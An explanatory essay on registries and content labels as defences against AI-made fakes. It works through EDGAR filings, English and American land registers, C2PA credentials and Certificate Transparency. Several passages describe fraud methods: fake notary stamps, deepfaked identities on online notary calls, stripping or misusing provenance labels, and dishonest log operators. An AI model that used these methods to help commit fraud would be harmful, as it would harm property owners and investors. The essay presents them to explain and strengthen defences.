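# Authoritative registries and content provenance as defences against synthetic deception

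## What do registries and content labels each check?

Synthetic deception means misleading someone with AI-generated or AI-altered text, images, audio, video or documents. Registries and content labels are two kinds of defence that don't require anyone to spot the fake. A registry is a record, kept by an accountable body or in a public log, that people can check a claim against. Examples include land registers, company filings and lists of approved text-message senders. A content label is information about a piece of content's origin that travels with the content or is embedded in it. The best-known labels are Content Credentials, which are blocks of signed data that follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. Watermarks, which are signals that a program hides in the pixels or sound, are also common.

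### One fake video, two checks

Suppose a fake video spreads in which a bank's chief executive announces that the bank is insolvent. The bank's parent company has shares on an American exchange, so it must report major events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, which publishes the reports in a database named EDGAR. The SEC's *How to Read an 8-K*, a guide to the form that companies use for urgent news, lists bankruptcy and receivership among the events they must disclose. A viewer searches EDGAR and finds no report of either from the parent company.

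A second viewer opens the video in a tool that reads origin data. If the forger carelessly left that data in, the tool shows a Content Credential from an AI video service. More likely it shows nothing, because the forger stripped the data or used a generator that never adds any.

The first viewer checked whether the official record contains the announcement, and the second checked where the file came from, but neither found out whether the bank is solvent. Companies have four business days to file most of these reports, so on Monday a failing bank's record can be as empty as a healthy one's. The bankruptcy item applies only once there is a court filing, and a bank can owe more than it owns for some time before that. Origin data doesn't establish solvency either, because a genuine recording can show an executive who is lying or misinformed, and a fake can appear in the same week that a bank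 fails.

Provenance, meaning where content came from and how people changed it, is therefore separate from truth. *Public content provenance for organizations* (2025), by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes provenance as supplying facts about a file's history "without making assertions about the value or truth of the content itself". The two viewers do get a reason to discount the video. If it came from an AI service and the company has filed nothing, the video stops counting as evidence of insolvency, and they know no more about the bank's finances than they did on Sunday.

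A third viewer might just study the face and the voice, which works badly. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), a study of how well people detect AI-made faces, reports that untrained people in many earlier experiments did little better than guess. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, silent five-second clips of people speaking in public. The volunteers correctly identified 52.6% of the AI-generated clips and 76.0% of the real ones. Short, silent clips are harder to judge than ordinary video, but sound may not help enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which people mistook voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time.

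Automatic classifiers do well on some tests and poorly on others. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), a detector reached 94.5% accuracy, while people managed 71.2% on fake speech and 64.1% on real speech. On the DF26 clips, nine detectors scored between 44.0 and 69.7 on a standard measure where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect, though they had scored 75.6 to 94.3 on a collection of face swaps and talking heads. Retraining the best of them on one recent generator's clips raised its score above 93 on three commercial generators absent from its training, but retraining it on a different generator's clips lowered its average. A detector's flags are also less reliable when synthetic items are rare. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 1% of items are synthetic, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest.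 Only about 48% of its flags are correct. Such a tool can help an editor choose which files to check more closely, but it is a poor basis for telling the public that a given video is false.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Many registries and labels use the same few cryptographic tools. A one-line notice from the bank's press office, "Results on 4 May", is enough to illustrate them.

A hash is a short value that software computes from a file and that changes if any bit of the file changes. SHA-256, a common method for computing hashes, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. A reader who knows the right hash for the notice can tell whether a copy differs from the original. But a forger who changes the notice's date to 14 May can compute a new hash and publish that too.

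A digital signature closes this gap. The press office holds a pair of mathematically linked keys, which are very long numbers, and keeps one secret while publishing the other. Its software combines the notice's hash with the secret key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can test whether the notice and signature match. If a forger changes the 4 to a 14, the test fails, and the forger cannot make a new signature that passes without the secret key.

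A forger can make a new pair of keys, sign a false notice with them and publish the public key online under a bank's name. The signature will then pass the mathematical check, so the reader needs some other reason to think that the key belongs to the bank. A certificate provides one. It is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular name. Certificate authorities are organisations that issue certificates, ideally after checking the applicant's identity. Since anybody can set up as an authority, the reader's software also consults a trust list, which is a published list of the certificate authorities or signers whose signatures the software accepts.

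When every link holds, the reader knows that someone with the bank's key signed exactly this notice. The notice could still be wrong, and the results may come out on 6 May. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), makes the same point about signed media, that validated provenance data does not prove the content true and that how far to trust the content depends on how far one trusts the signer. Thieves can also steal keys, impostors can fool authorities, and a trust list can go out of date. The signature alone does not show when the office signed, so a timestamping service, usually a third party, computes a hash over the document and the time together. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security prefers outside parties for such jobs, reasoning that organisations gain little trust by vouching for their own records.

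The Centre compares this to the work of a notary, who confirms the signatory's identity, witnesses the signature, stamps the document and records the act in a register. A court that doubts the document can examine the stamp, ask the notary to check the register, or ask the professional association whether the notary is licensed. The stamp stays with the document, as a content label stays with a file, while the register remains in the notary's office. The association's list of licence holders corresponds to a trust list.

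### Three kinds of registry

The oldest kind of registry records legal facts. A land or company register has an official keeper, and courts treat its entries as fact, or as strong evidence of it. Company filings on EDGAR provide weaker assurance. Companies face penalties for false statements, but the regulator publishes the filings without vouching for each one.

Users can add entries to an append-only public log, but nobody can remove or alter one without being detected. The leading example is Certificate Transparency, a system of logs of website certificates. It uses a tree of hashes (a Merkle tree) that lets outsiders check that a log's operator has not changed or removed past entries. This kind of log does not check whether entries are true, so a false entry is caught only after it has been added, when a monitor (a person or program that watches for false entries) notices it.

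Registries of approved names or keys list who may do something, such as send texts under a company's name, give financial advice, or sign media that a checking tool will accept. A listing means approval, so these registries are only as reliable as the checks their keepers make before adding a name.

Fraudsters exploit people who mistake a record of submitted statements for a register of approved firms. In the United States, "exempt reporting advisers", firms that advise only private funds, file some information with the SEC and appear on its systems but do not register with it. The SEC has warned that scammers use these filings to look legitimate. It also tells investors that a filing is no evidence of registration and that the agency issues no registration certificates. Opalesque (2026), a trade publication on investment funds, adds that the SEC does not review such an adviser's abilities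 or qualifications. According to the SEC's *False Forms ADV Filings* (2026), the regulator charged 38 entities in August 2026 with misrepresentations in Form ADV, the form that investment advisers file. It alleges that they used the filings to pose as legitimate American firms and lure retail investors.

### Three kinds of content label

Signed metadata is descriptive data that a program attaches to a file and protects with a digital signature. In the C2PA standard, this is a manifest, a signed block of statements about the file's origin and edits. It can hold a lot of detail, and it includes a hash of the content, which makes later changes to the file detectable. It is also easily lost, since a screenshot doesn't copy it and some social media sites remove it during upload. Older kinds of metadata, such as the Exif data in which cameras record the date and settings, are normally unsigned.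 Young and colleagues describe how an attacker could edit the date in such data to make an old picture of a catastrophe look current.

A watermark is part of the content itself. An encoder makes slight changes to the image or sound, and a matching decoder can often recover the signal later, even after compression or cropping. The signal can carry only a little information, perhaps a reference number, and the decoder sometimes misses a watermark or detects one that isn't there. Official guidance and industry disagree about how to classify watermarking. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security says that it is not a provenance mechanism, while Young and colleagues count it among their three core technologies. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Young and colleagues mostly want a watermark to point back to a Content Credential that has gone missing.

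Unlike the other methods, fingerprinting adds nothing to the file. Software computes a fingerprint from the picture or sound, much as it would compute a hash, except that the fingerprint stays similar after small edits. A fingerprint doesn't record the file's maker, date or history, so it is useful only if someone has already stored the fingerprint of a known item in a database, with a note of what the item was, for new files to be matched against. Platforms find known child abuse images and copyrighted material this way.

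Suppose the bank keeps a database of fingerprints for every video it has released. A cropped copy of a real interview would match its original. The invented announcement would have no match if the forger generated it from scratch. But if the forger changed only the mouth and voice in a real interview, the pictures could well match the genuine recording, because the method is designed to tolerate small edits. Young and colleagues recommend that a person review possible matches.

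All three labels depend on a registry. Signed metadata needs a trust list, and the fingerprint needs its database. A watermark that carries a reference number needs a manifest store, a database from which a checker can recover lost Content Credentials.

### Four tests

Jia and colleagues propose judging each method by the claim it can support, which is a better rule than ranking methods by general strength. Applying this rule means asking what a positive result proves, how someone could forge that result, what a missing result means, and who must act for the defence to work.

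A positive result usually proves less than people suppose. An insolvency notice on EDGAR would show that someone with access to the filing system submitted it in the company's name. A valid Content Credential on the video would show that the holder of a particular key attached statements to that exact file. Jia and colleagues therefore distinguish origin, factual truth, attribution and permission, and they note that a signed history can be authentic and still omit the event that matters.

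Forgers rarely need to break the cryptography or tamper with stored records. In November 2016 a false takeover offer for Fitbit appeared on EDGAR, the SEC's filing system, and briefly pushed up the share price. The SEC (2017) alleged that an engineer had opened an email account in a stranger's name, used it to get access to EDGAR, and listed the stranger as finance chief of the supposed bidder. The profit was about $3,100. According to Law360's *SEC Claims Crypto Firms' Bogus Filings Fueled $130M Scam*, the SEC has since sued two firms that allegedly posed as "the world's largest hedge fund" and submitted bogus filings.

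Labels have similar weak points. Young and colleagues describe reversal attacks, which make synthetic content appear authentic or authentic content appear synthetic. In one, the attacker strips the label from an AI-made image, then signs a screen capture of it with a stolen certificate and a statement that a camera took it. In another, the attacker uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to a genuine photograph. The tool accurately records that AI changed the picture, and a crude checker then displays the photograph as AI-made.

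A missing result is the hardest to interpret. Suppose the bank signs a share *c* of its genuine videos, and each signature survives until the video reaches the viewer with probability *D*, which Jia and colleagues call durability. A genuine video then arrives without a label with probability 1 − *cD*. A forger who lacks the bank's key can produce only videos without the bank's label. A missing label therefore multiplies the odds that the video is fake by 1/(1 − *cD*). If the bank signs everything but only 30% of signatures survive, the factor is about 1.4, which is weak evidence of a fake. If 99% survive, the factor is 100.

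The same reasoning applies to registries, with legal duty in place of *c*. Monday's empty EDGAR page means little, but by the following Monday, after the deadline, it is decent evidence that there was no bankruptcy filing to report. Where there is no duty or habit of labelling, a missing label leaves open whether the material is genuine, and treating it as a sign of deception does harm. Young and colleagues worry that people who grow used to labels will doubt genuine material without them, such as footage of atrocities from witnesses who had no provenance tools.

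The filing check protects people only if the company files, the SEC publishes, and the viewer knows that EDGAR exists and looks there. The label check depends on more parties. A camera or software maker must sign the content, a certificate authority must issue certificates carefully, someone must remove stolen certificates from the trust list, and a platform must keep the data and show it. Labels that mark content as AI-made also require the cooperation of whichever generator the deceiver picks, and Young and colleagues concede that malicious content from open-source models will not carry them. By contrast, the bank has every reason to sign its own genuine videos.

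## How do forgers get past a land registry?

Forgers were attacking land registers long before generative AI existed. In the cases that follow, as with the false Fitbit bid on EDGAR, they tried to get the record's keeper, or someone the keeper relied on, to accept a false entry. The stage at which that happens depends on which of two designs the register follows.

### Titles in England and Wales, deeds in most American states

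In England and Wales, a government department called HM Land Registry keeps a register of property titles. Being entered as a property's owner makes someone its legal owner, even if the entry relied on a forged document, until the registry or a court corrects it. According to HM Land Registry's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026), the register contains more than 27 million titles and covers over 90% of the land. The state guarantees the register, so people who lose money through a mistake in it, including one that a forger caused, can claim compensation, known as an indemnity.

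In most American states, a county recorder or court clerk files a copy of each deed, the signed document by which an owner transfers land. The public can search these files, but the recorder or clerk does not rule on whether a deed is valid. Specialists trace past deeds to work out who owns the land, and the buyer can take out private title insurance in case the specialists miss something. A forged deed generally transfers nothing in American law, so a buyer who paid a forger in good faith doesn't get the land and, without insurance, can only pursue the forger. The true owner keeps the land but has to clear the forged deed from the public record, often by going to court.

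A file of deeds is therefore closer to EDGAR than to the English register.

### Where someone checks the seller's identity

Suppose a landlord, Anna, owns a house in Leeds with no mortgage, and a forger wants to sell it in her name. The register has been open to the public since 1990, so the forger can look up the owner's name and see that no lender has a claim on the house. The forger approaches an estate agent, who may have to verify a client's identity under British law, and hires a conveyancer, a lawyer or licensed specialist who handles property transfers. The forger shows both of them a false passport in Anna's name. The buyer's own conveyancer orders an official copy of the register and finds Anna listed as the owner. This check shows that Anna can sell the house, but not that the seller is Anna.

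The buyer's conveyancer applies to HM Land Registry to change the owner's name only after the buyer has paid, collected the keys and settled the tax on the purchase. Caseworkers compare the application with the register and ask for anything missing. They send around 800,000 such requests in a typical year, and HM Land Registry's *Performance report* (2025) lists identity verification among the most common reasons. But they are judging paperwork, and by then a forger with consistent false papers has already got past the people who saw the passport. HM Land Registry's *Protecting property rights* (2026) describes conveyancers' role in maintaining the integrity of the property system as vital.

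Jones (2026) reports in *55 property hijacking attempts 'highlight need for trusted ID process'* that in 2021 fraudsters used stolen identity details and forged documents to pose as Mike Hall, a clergyman, and sold his mortgage-free house in Luton for £131,000. By the time he found out, the house had a new owner, was empty and was being renovated. HM Land Registry eventually restored his title, but he needed years of legal action to get the house back. This fraud happened before convincing AI image generators were widely available.

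A sale of vacant land in Virginia can involve fewer checks. *Deed Fraud Study Final Report* (Jones, Raymond and colleagues, 2025) examined such sales for the state legislature. The forger searches public land records for an empty plot with no mortgage and collects the owner's details. State law requires an estate agent to get the owner's written consent before advertising the plot, but does not require the agent to verify the signer's identity. If the buyer pays cash, no mortgage lender reviews the transaction either.

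The first identity check usually comes when the parties sign at the closing and a notary asks the seller for identification. In many sales, nobody else asks. The deed then goes to the clerk of the local court. Virginia's clerks must file any document that appears to contain the necessary information, signatures and proof of notarisation, even if they think it is a forgery.

That makes the notary's stamp valuable to a forger. In May 2024 the American Land Title Association (ALTA), which represents title insurers, asked firms which notary problems were at least somewhat common in attempts to impersonate a seller. Among firms that had experienced such attempts, the two most common answers were fake notary credentials (43%) and a real notary's credentials used without permission (31%), neither of which requires a notary to take part. A false identity document that fooled a notary in person was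 named by 26%, a notary who was in on the crime by 22%, and forgers who passed the checks for online notarisation by only 7% (ALTA, 2024).

Jones, Raymond and colleagues point to a related weakness in digital seals. An online notary's seal carries a digital certificate, which lets software detect a forgery. If an office prints the deed and scans it, the certificate is lost and only a picture of the seal remains. A forger can paste that picture onto another deed, and a clerk who has to accept any deed that looks complete will file it.

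### How many forgeries get through?

HM Land Registry received 4,429,092 applications to create or change entries in the year to March 2025 and identified 86 of them, about one in 51,500, as fraudulent. The registry says it stopped fraudulent applications against property worth more than £59 million. It also made four indemnity payments for fraud and forgery, totalling £398,964.

These figures cover only detected fraud. The registry counts any forged transfer that nobody has noticed among the other 4.4 million applications. The indemnity payments reflect some of the fraud that got through, but with a delay, because victims take time to discover it and the registry takes time to investigate.

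For the following year, the trade press reported 55 cases, a figure that Novus Strategy, a property consultancy, obtained through a Freedom of Information request (Ahmed, 2026, *Property hijacking prompts need for better homeowner ID verification*). It counts attempts at "property hijacking", in which a fraudster uses forged documents to try to sell, mortgage or transfer a home (Property Industry Eye, *Fraudsters target dozens of homes in title hijack attempts*). The 55 and the previous year's 86 don't appear to measure the same thing, so the difference of more than a third may not be a real fall. The registry's annual report gives 63 fraudulent registrations prevented in the same twelve months, and the 55 are probably the subset in which someone posed as the owner.

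| | Year to March 2025 | Year to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications to create or change entries | 4,429,092 | 4,615,622 |
| Fraudulent applications detected or prevented | 86 | 63 |
| Value of property protected | over £59 million | over £63 million |
| Fraud and forgery claims paid | 4 | 5 |
| Amount paid | £398,964 | £779,088, plus £153,798 in costs |

It is fairer to compare 86 with 63, a fall of about a quarter, though the wording also changed, from applications "identified as fraudulent" to registrations "prevented". In any case, I would not make much of the fall, because one group can substantially change such a small annual total. The registry describes one investigation into a group of people and companies involved in 29 applications across London and the South East. The group's principal offender received a ten-year sentence in April 2025.

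Indemnity claims give a rough idea of how much fraud the registry misses. In the year to March 2026 it received nine new fraud claims worth about £6 million, roughly a tenth of the value of the property it protected. Some of those claims may fail, since the registry closed two others that year, valued at £985,000, without paying anything, and some may concern forgeries from earlier years. Still, if thousands of forged transfers were getting through each year, more than nine victims would probably have come forward. Successful forgery of English titles looks rare, although owners of empty property can take a long time to notice it.

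Criminals can also steal from people during a house purchase without changing the register. In payment diversion fraud, they pose as a solicitor or estate agent by email and give the buyer false bank details. HM Land Registry (2025) cites 143 reported cases in the year to March 2025, with losses of £11.7 million, compared with 86 fraudulent applications. The register cannot stop these frauds, because the buyer is buying from the real owner.

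### Is impersonation of sellers growing in the United States?

American figures are harder to interpret because there is no national register to count applications. The best evidence comes from ALTA's two surveys. In the first, 28% of firms had seen at least one attempt to impersonate a seller in 2023. In the second, conducted in spring 2026, 59% had seen one in 2025 (ALTA, 2026). ALTA's summary gives the earlier figure as "28% in 2024", but 2024 is the year of the survey. The share of firms that reported an attempt in the previous month also rose, from 19% to 45%.

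The first survey drew 783 responses and the second 245. If both were random samples, the margins of error would be about 3 and 6 percentage points, far too small to explain the gap. But firms chose whether to answer, and those that had met a fraudster may have been more likely to respond. About 145 firms in the second survey reported an attempt, against roughly 219 in the first. If the second survey had also drawn 783 responses, and none of the additional firms had seen an attempt, the share reporting one would have been about 19%. That extreme case is implausible, but it shows how much the result depends on who answered. Firm size also matters, because a firm that handles more sales is more likely to see at least one attempt. In the 2024 survey, about 70% of respondents handled 75 closings a month or fewer.

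The share of firms that see an attempt is also a poor measure of the risk in any one sale. Suppose every firm handled 600 sales a year and attempts occurred at random. Then 28% of firms would see an attempt if about one sale in 1,800 involved one, and 59% would if the rate were one in 670. Neither rate is comparable with the English rate of one in 51,500, because English applications include mortgages and other routine changes, and ALTA's firms also count attempts they stopped long before anyone filed a deed.

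Attempts probably became more common between 2023 and 2025, though they may not have doubled. Among firms that had seen an attempt, the share that had paid a related claim also rose, from 16% in the first survey to 25% in the second. Half of the firms that had paid and disclosed their average costs reported averages above $100,000. Randall (2026), in *Real estate deed theft is surging*, puts American losses to property fraud at $275 million in 2025, but that includes more than forged deeds.

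### Open records and deepfakes

Public land records help forgers choose targets. Jones, Raymond and colleagues describe how a forger can use them to find vacant land without a mortgage and to gather details for impersonating its owner. Images of old deeds also show signatures and notary stamps that a forger can copy. In ALTA's 2024 survey, 85% of firms that had experienced attempts said vacant land was at least a somewhat common target, compared with 12% for primary residences. Firms also said attempts were more common in counties where anyone can read land records free online than in counties that require an account. This comparison rests on firms' impressions rather than measured rates, and counties with free online records may differ in other ways, such as having more vacant land.

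Closing the records would also hurt honest people who use them. HM Land Registry advises prospective tenants to look up a property's owner before paying a deposit, because bogus landlords let out homes they do not own. England and Wales have had an open register for decades and detect little title fraud, so openness alone does not lead to widespread fraud. The Virginia study lists narrower options, including requiring logins to view deed images, recording who viewed them, and redacting signatures and notary details. These would make stamps harder to copy while still letting buyers check who owns a property.

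Deepfakes threaten the identity check. Virginia lets online notaries verify a seller by combining two methods, such as an identity document and a quiz about past addresses and loans. Jones, Raymond and colleagues explain how a forger could beat both. AI tools can produce a realistic driving licence with the owner's real name and birth date, and face-swapping software can put the owner's face on the forger during the video call. The forger may be able to buy the quiz answers, because criminals have been stealing and trading such personal data for years.

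The surveys suggest that forgers had little need for this in 2023. Few firms saw anyone beat the online checks, and 83% said a seller's refusal to meet or take voice or video calls was a common warning sign. Avoiding meetings and calls was still a leading warning sign in the 2026 survey. A forger with a convincing live deepfake would have less reason to avoid a call, so most of the forgers that firms caught were probably not using one. But firms cannot report the forgers who fooled them. As deepfakes improve, a seller's willingness to appear on camera will become weaker evidence of honesty.

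Peter Gatenby of Novus Strategy, whom Ahmed quotes, argues that AI-made documents could pass checks designed for older kinds of fraud, so today's English figures may understate the coming risk. His firm advises on the identity systems that would address the problem, and the registry's figures do not yet show a rise. His argument is still reasonable, because a fraud that passes the checks would not appear in those figures until the owner noticed it.

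### Guarding the point of entry

Some defences involve the true owner. HM Land Registry's free Property Alert service emails account holders when somebody applies to change the record of a property they are watching. In one case, the registry received an application to transfer a bungalow for £360,000, well below the average for the area. The owners received an alert, visited the bungalow, and found new locks and a "For Sale" sign. They contacted the registry, which cancelled the application. The sign suggests that the fraudsters planned to resell the bungalow, so the alert may also have protected an innocent buyer.

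An alert helps only if the owner reads the email and objects. It also arrives late, because an innocent buyer will usually have paid by the time somebody applies for registration. Coverage is limited too, with just over 900,000 accounts in March 2026, about one for every 30 titles, although one account can watch several properties. Owners with alerts do much the same job as the monitors who watch public logs of website certificates.

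A counter-fraud restriction, which an owner can add to the register, acts earlier. It stops the registry from registering a sale or mortgage until a conveyancer certifies that the person who signed is the registered owner. This suits landlords and owners of second homes, who are unlikely to notice a stranger showing buyers around. But it relies on one more professional examining the same kind of evidence, and a good enough forgery could fool that person too. Gatenby notes that nobody separately tracks forged identity documents or fraudulent certificates from conveyancers, so it is hard to know how often this happens.

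To improve the evidence, the registry has also accepted qualified electronic signatures since August 2025. A provider confirms the signer's identity beforehand with biometric checks such as facial recognition. This is a stronger safeguard than a witness, who may not know the signer, but if a deepfake passes the provider's check, the forger holds a valid signature in the owner's name.

American reforms have mostly focused on the clerks who accept documents for filing. A Texas law that took effect in September 2025 lets clerks who suspect fraud delay a filing, ask for more information and consult a county or district attorney. They can refuse the document if the attorney finds it fraudulent or the filer does not respond. North Carolina lets officials refuse a document after consulting the district attorney and protects those who act in good faith. Martinez (2026), in *More deed theft laws pass,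 but most states are still lagging*, counted three more states that passed laws against title fraud in the second quarter of 2026 and over two dozen that were still considering reforms or had no relevant law.

Virginia's clerks were wary of such powers. Their representatives told the study's advisory group that the state's 120 clerks' offices have very different resources and would apply the rule unevenly, and they worried about the extra work. Clerks also see only the finished document, so a well-made forgery would still pass. The power to refuse documents would catch careless forgers, which has some value because the most common trick is a fake stamp. Another option in the study is to check the notary's number against the state's database, which would catch invented notaries but not stolen credentials. For stolen credentials, the study proposes alerting notaries whenever somebody files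 a document under their name.

### Does the register remove forgery or move it?

The evidence mostly favours the second answer. A register makes it nearly useless to forge a deed as proof of ownership, because a buyer can look up the owner. The forger must instead become the owner on paper, and whether that works depends on whoever checks the forger's identity. That check was decisive in Hall's case and in the American cases with fake notary stamps.

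Checks made before an entry can reduce fraud, and their number and quality seem to matter more than how well the record is protected afterwards. English forgers have to get past a conveyancer, and often an estate agent, before they can profit. They then have to get past the registry, and perhaps an alert, before the theft is complete. The small number of indemnity claims suggests that few manage it. A forger in Virginia may face only one check, by an untrained notary, or none if the notary's stamp is fake. The two systems differ in many other ways, so the gap in reported fraud can't be attributed to design alone.

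When a forger gets a false entry into a title register, the entry has legal force until someone corrects it, and later buyers will rely on it without asking questions. The state's guarantee covers some of the losses. In 2025-26, for example, HM Land Registry paid £580,183 over a single forged transfer.

Generative AI makes passports, faces and voices cheaper to fake, but it doesn't change what the register already contains. The most promising check in the Virginia study may therefore be a simple letter. Before listing a property, the agent would write to the owner at the address in the tax records and ask whether the sale is genuine. A forger can fake any document the agent requests, but the letter goes to an address that was on file before the forger appeared. Forgers might respond by changing the address first, so the study also suggests publishing the date of every change. No state requires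 such a letter, estate agents in the advisory group called it burdensome, and nobody has yet measured how well it works. But the firms in ALTA's 2026 survey rated direct contact with the seller among their most useful tools, alongside identity checks and multifactor authentication.

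## How does Certificate Transparency expose a false certificate?

In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of fraudulent website certificates. One covered Google's domains, and someone used it to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Browsers accepted the certificate because DigiNotar was on their trust lists. Google learned of it only weeks later, when a user in Iran reported a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in list of the keys used by Google's own sites. Most other sites had no such protection, and their owners had no way to find out that a certificate in their name existed.

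Other authorities could have caused the same damage. Browsers trust hundreds of them, and nearly any of them can issue a certificate for any website, so a bank that chooses its own authority carefully can still be harmed by a careless one. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), a post by a company that carries a large share of web traffic, credits the break-in with motivating Certificate Transparency. The system makes it hard for an authority to issue a working certificate in secret but, like a property alert, relies on the true owner to object.

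### From request to public log

Suppose the bank wants a new certificate for its website. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, describes the usual steps. The bank's certificate authority checks that the bank controls the web address, then submits a draft certificate to several public logs. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp, which contains the time, the log's identity and a signature that also covers the certificate's contents. The timestamp is the log operator's promise to add the certificate to the log within a set period, typically up to 24 hours. The authority copies the timestamps into the finished certificate and gives it to the bank.

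When a customer visits the site, the browser checks the authority's signature and then the promises. Chrome, Firefox and Safari require at least two promises, or three if the certificate is valid for more than 180 days, and these must come from at least two operators. Each browser trusts only seven or eight operators. All three reject a certificate without enough valid promises, even if a trusted authority signed it.

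Monitors download every new log entry, and many of them alert a customer when a certificate names the customer's domain. Anyone can run a monitor, but it usually can't determine whether a certificate is false, because only the bank knows whether it asked for one.

### Checking a four-entry log by hand

So far the bank has to trust the operator that an entry is in the log and will stay there. A log can hold a billion entries, and downloading them all to check one is impractical, so log operators arrange the entries in a Merkle tree. This structure combines the entries' hashes in pairs until a single value, the root, represents the whole log.

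Real logs use SHA-256, which is too laborious to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy rule. The rule combines two numbers by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results, and keeping the last two digits. In this example, certificates A, B, C and D have the hashes 12, 47, 85 and 31.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combine A and B | 3 × 12 + 7 × 47 = 365 | 65 |
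| Combine C and D | 3 × 85 + 7 × 31 = 472 | 72 |
| Combine the two results into the root | 3 × 65 + 7 × 72 = 699 | 99 |

The operator signs the root, 99, and publishes it. When someone who holds certificate C wants to check that it is in the log, the operator supplies an inclusion proof, which here consists of two numbers, 31 (the hash of D) and 65 (the combined value of A and B). The checker computes C's hash, 85, and combines it with 31 to get 72, then combines 65 with 72 to get 99. This matches the signed root, so C is in the log, and the checker did not need to see A, B or D.

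A false certificate with the hash 86 would fail. Combining 86 with 31 gives 75, and combining 65 with 75 gives 20 instead of 99. A cheating operator could make it pass under the toy rule by supplying 2 in place of 31, since 3 × 86 + 7 × 2 is 272, which leads back to 72 and then to 99. The proof is secure because nobody knows how to find such substitutes for SHA-256.

Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. Four entries need two hashes, about a thousand need ten, and about a billion need 30, since 2^30 is about 1.07 billion. Each SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the proof for a billion-entry log is 960 bytes. A full list of the entries' hashes would take about 32 gigabytes.

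A monitor can use the same arithmetic to check whether an operator has changed old entries. Suppose the monitor saved the root, 65, when the log held only A and B. After C and D arrive, the operator publishes the new root, 99, and supplies a consistency proof, here the single number 72. The monitor combines 65 with 72, gets 99, and knows that the new log contains the old one unchanged. If the operator had replaced B in the meantime, the left half of the tree would no longer come to 65, and with SHA-256 the operator could not find a number that combines with 65 to give the new root. Consistency proofs need a few more hashes when the old log's size isn't a power of two, but they stay short.

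### What a dishonest log operator can do

A log operator can sign a promise to add a certificate and then never add it. Monitors read the log and find nothing wrong. The browser accepts the certificate because it checks the promise but does not ask for an inclusion proof. Treitz found that no major browser he examined asks for this proof, for reasons of efficiency and privacy. Asking a log about a particular certificate would reveal which site the user was visiting.

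An operator can also keep two trees, showing the one with the false certificate to the victims and the other to everyone else. Both trees only ever grow, so every reader's consistency proofs succeed. Readers can detect the deception only by comparing the roots they have each received.

Chrome has a partial remedy. For users who opt in, it sends a random sample of the promises they receive to a Google monitor, which checks that the certificates are in the logs. Treitz tested these audits with Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks and can prove that none exist under stated assumptions. In the model, plain Certificate Transparency reliably identifies the culprit behind a false certificate only if the log is honest. Adding Chrome's audits removes the need for that assumption, but adding gossiping, a rival proposal in which the parties compare their views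 of a log, does not.

A proof about a model gives less assurance against an attack on a few people, who may not have opted in to audits or may use a browser that does none, such as Firefox or Safari. But browsers require two log operators to promise to record each certificate, so hiding a false one from the logs takes two dishonest or hacked operators as well as a bad authority, whereas in 2011 one hacked authority was enough.

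### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

In the Fina case, the logs recorded the certificates, but the company whose address was on them failed to notice for more than 18 months.

Cloudflare runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up where websites are. About 60% of the queries arrive unencrypted. Devices that use the encrypted versions first check a certificate for 1.1.1.1. An impostor with such a certificate could see which sites people were looking up and send them to the wrong ones.

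Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it had been testing its issuing system and entered the addresses incorrectly. The certificates fit that account, since they name a fictional company, TEST D.D., and list domains such as test11.hr, most of them unregistered. Fina revoked five of the certificates within about half an hour. The other seven stayed valid for between about nine days and more than three months.

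Fina submitted the certificates to the public logs, where anyone could have found them. Cloudflare operates logs itself and runs a monitor that warns its customers about exactly this kind of problem, and it admitted to three failures in watching its own names:

- Its system did not raise alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses.
- Even if alerts had arrived, it did not filter them well enough for staff to pick out a false certificate among its enormous number of legitimate ones.
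- Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all of its domains.

Outsiders raised the alarm. On 1 September 2025 someone posted about a suspicious certificate on Hacker News, a technology forum. The next day Cloudflare received a report through its programme for disclosing security flaws, but staff misrouted it, as they did a second report early on 3 September. Later that morning the right team finally saw a message on a public Certificate Transparency mailing list. Cloudflare declared an incident within 70 minutes of the message, Microsoft began blocking the certificates that evening, and Fina revoked the last three the next morning.

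To exploit the certificates, an attacker would have needed a matching secret key, victims whose software trusted Fina, and a way to intercept their traffic. Microsoft's trust list included Fina, but Apple's, Android's, Mozilla's and Chrome's did not. Cloudflare searched the history of internet routes and found no sign that anyone had diverted traffic meant for 1.1.1.1. It found no other evidence of abuse, but said it could not see an attacker positioned between a user and its servers. It also could not verify Fina's statement that it had destroyed the secret keys. A careless test is by far the most likely explanation, but the evidence doesn't rule out malicious use.

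The discovery also depended on luck, as Cloudflare acknowledged. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most programs that look up addresses do not. An unlogged Fina certificate for 1.1.1.1 would have worked just as well with those programs, and a hacker in control of Fina's keys would have had good reason not to log it.

### How a few browser makers made logging the norm

Certificate authorities log their certificates mainly because browsers reject unlogged ones, and the prospect of selling certificates that don't work deters authorities more than most fines would. The rules for issuing certificates are separate from browsers' requirements. In December 2025, after some authorities had used logs that Apple did not trust, the question arose whether they had to revoke the certificates. Gable (2025), in the discussion *Why didn’t apple trust Wyvern2027h1 and sphinx2027h1 ctlog?*, answered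 that the certificates broke no rule but might not work in all browsers, so their holders should probably replace them.

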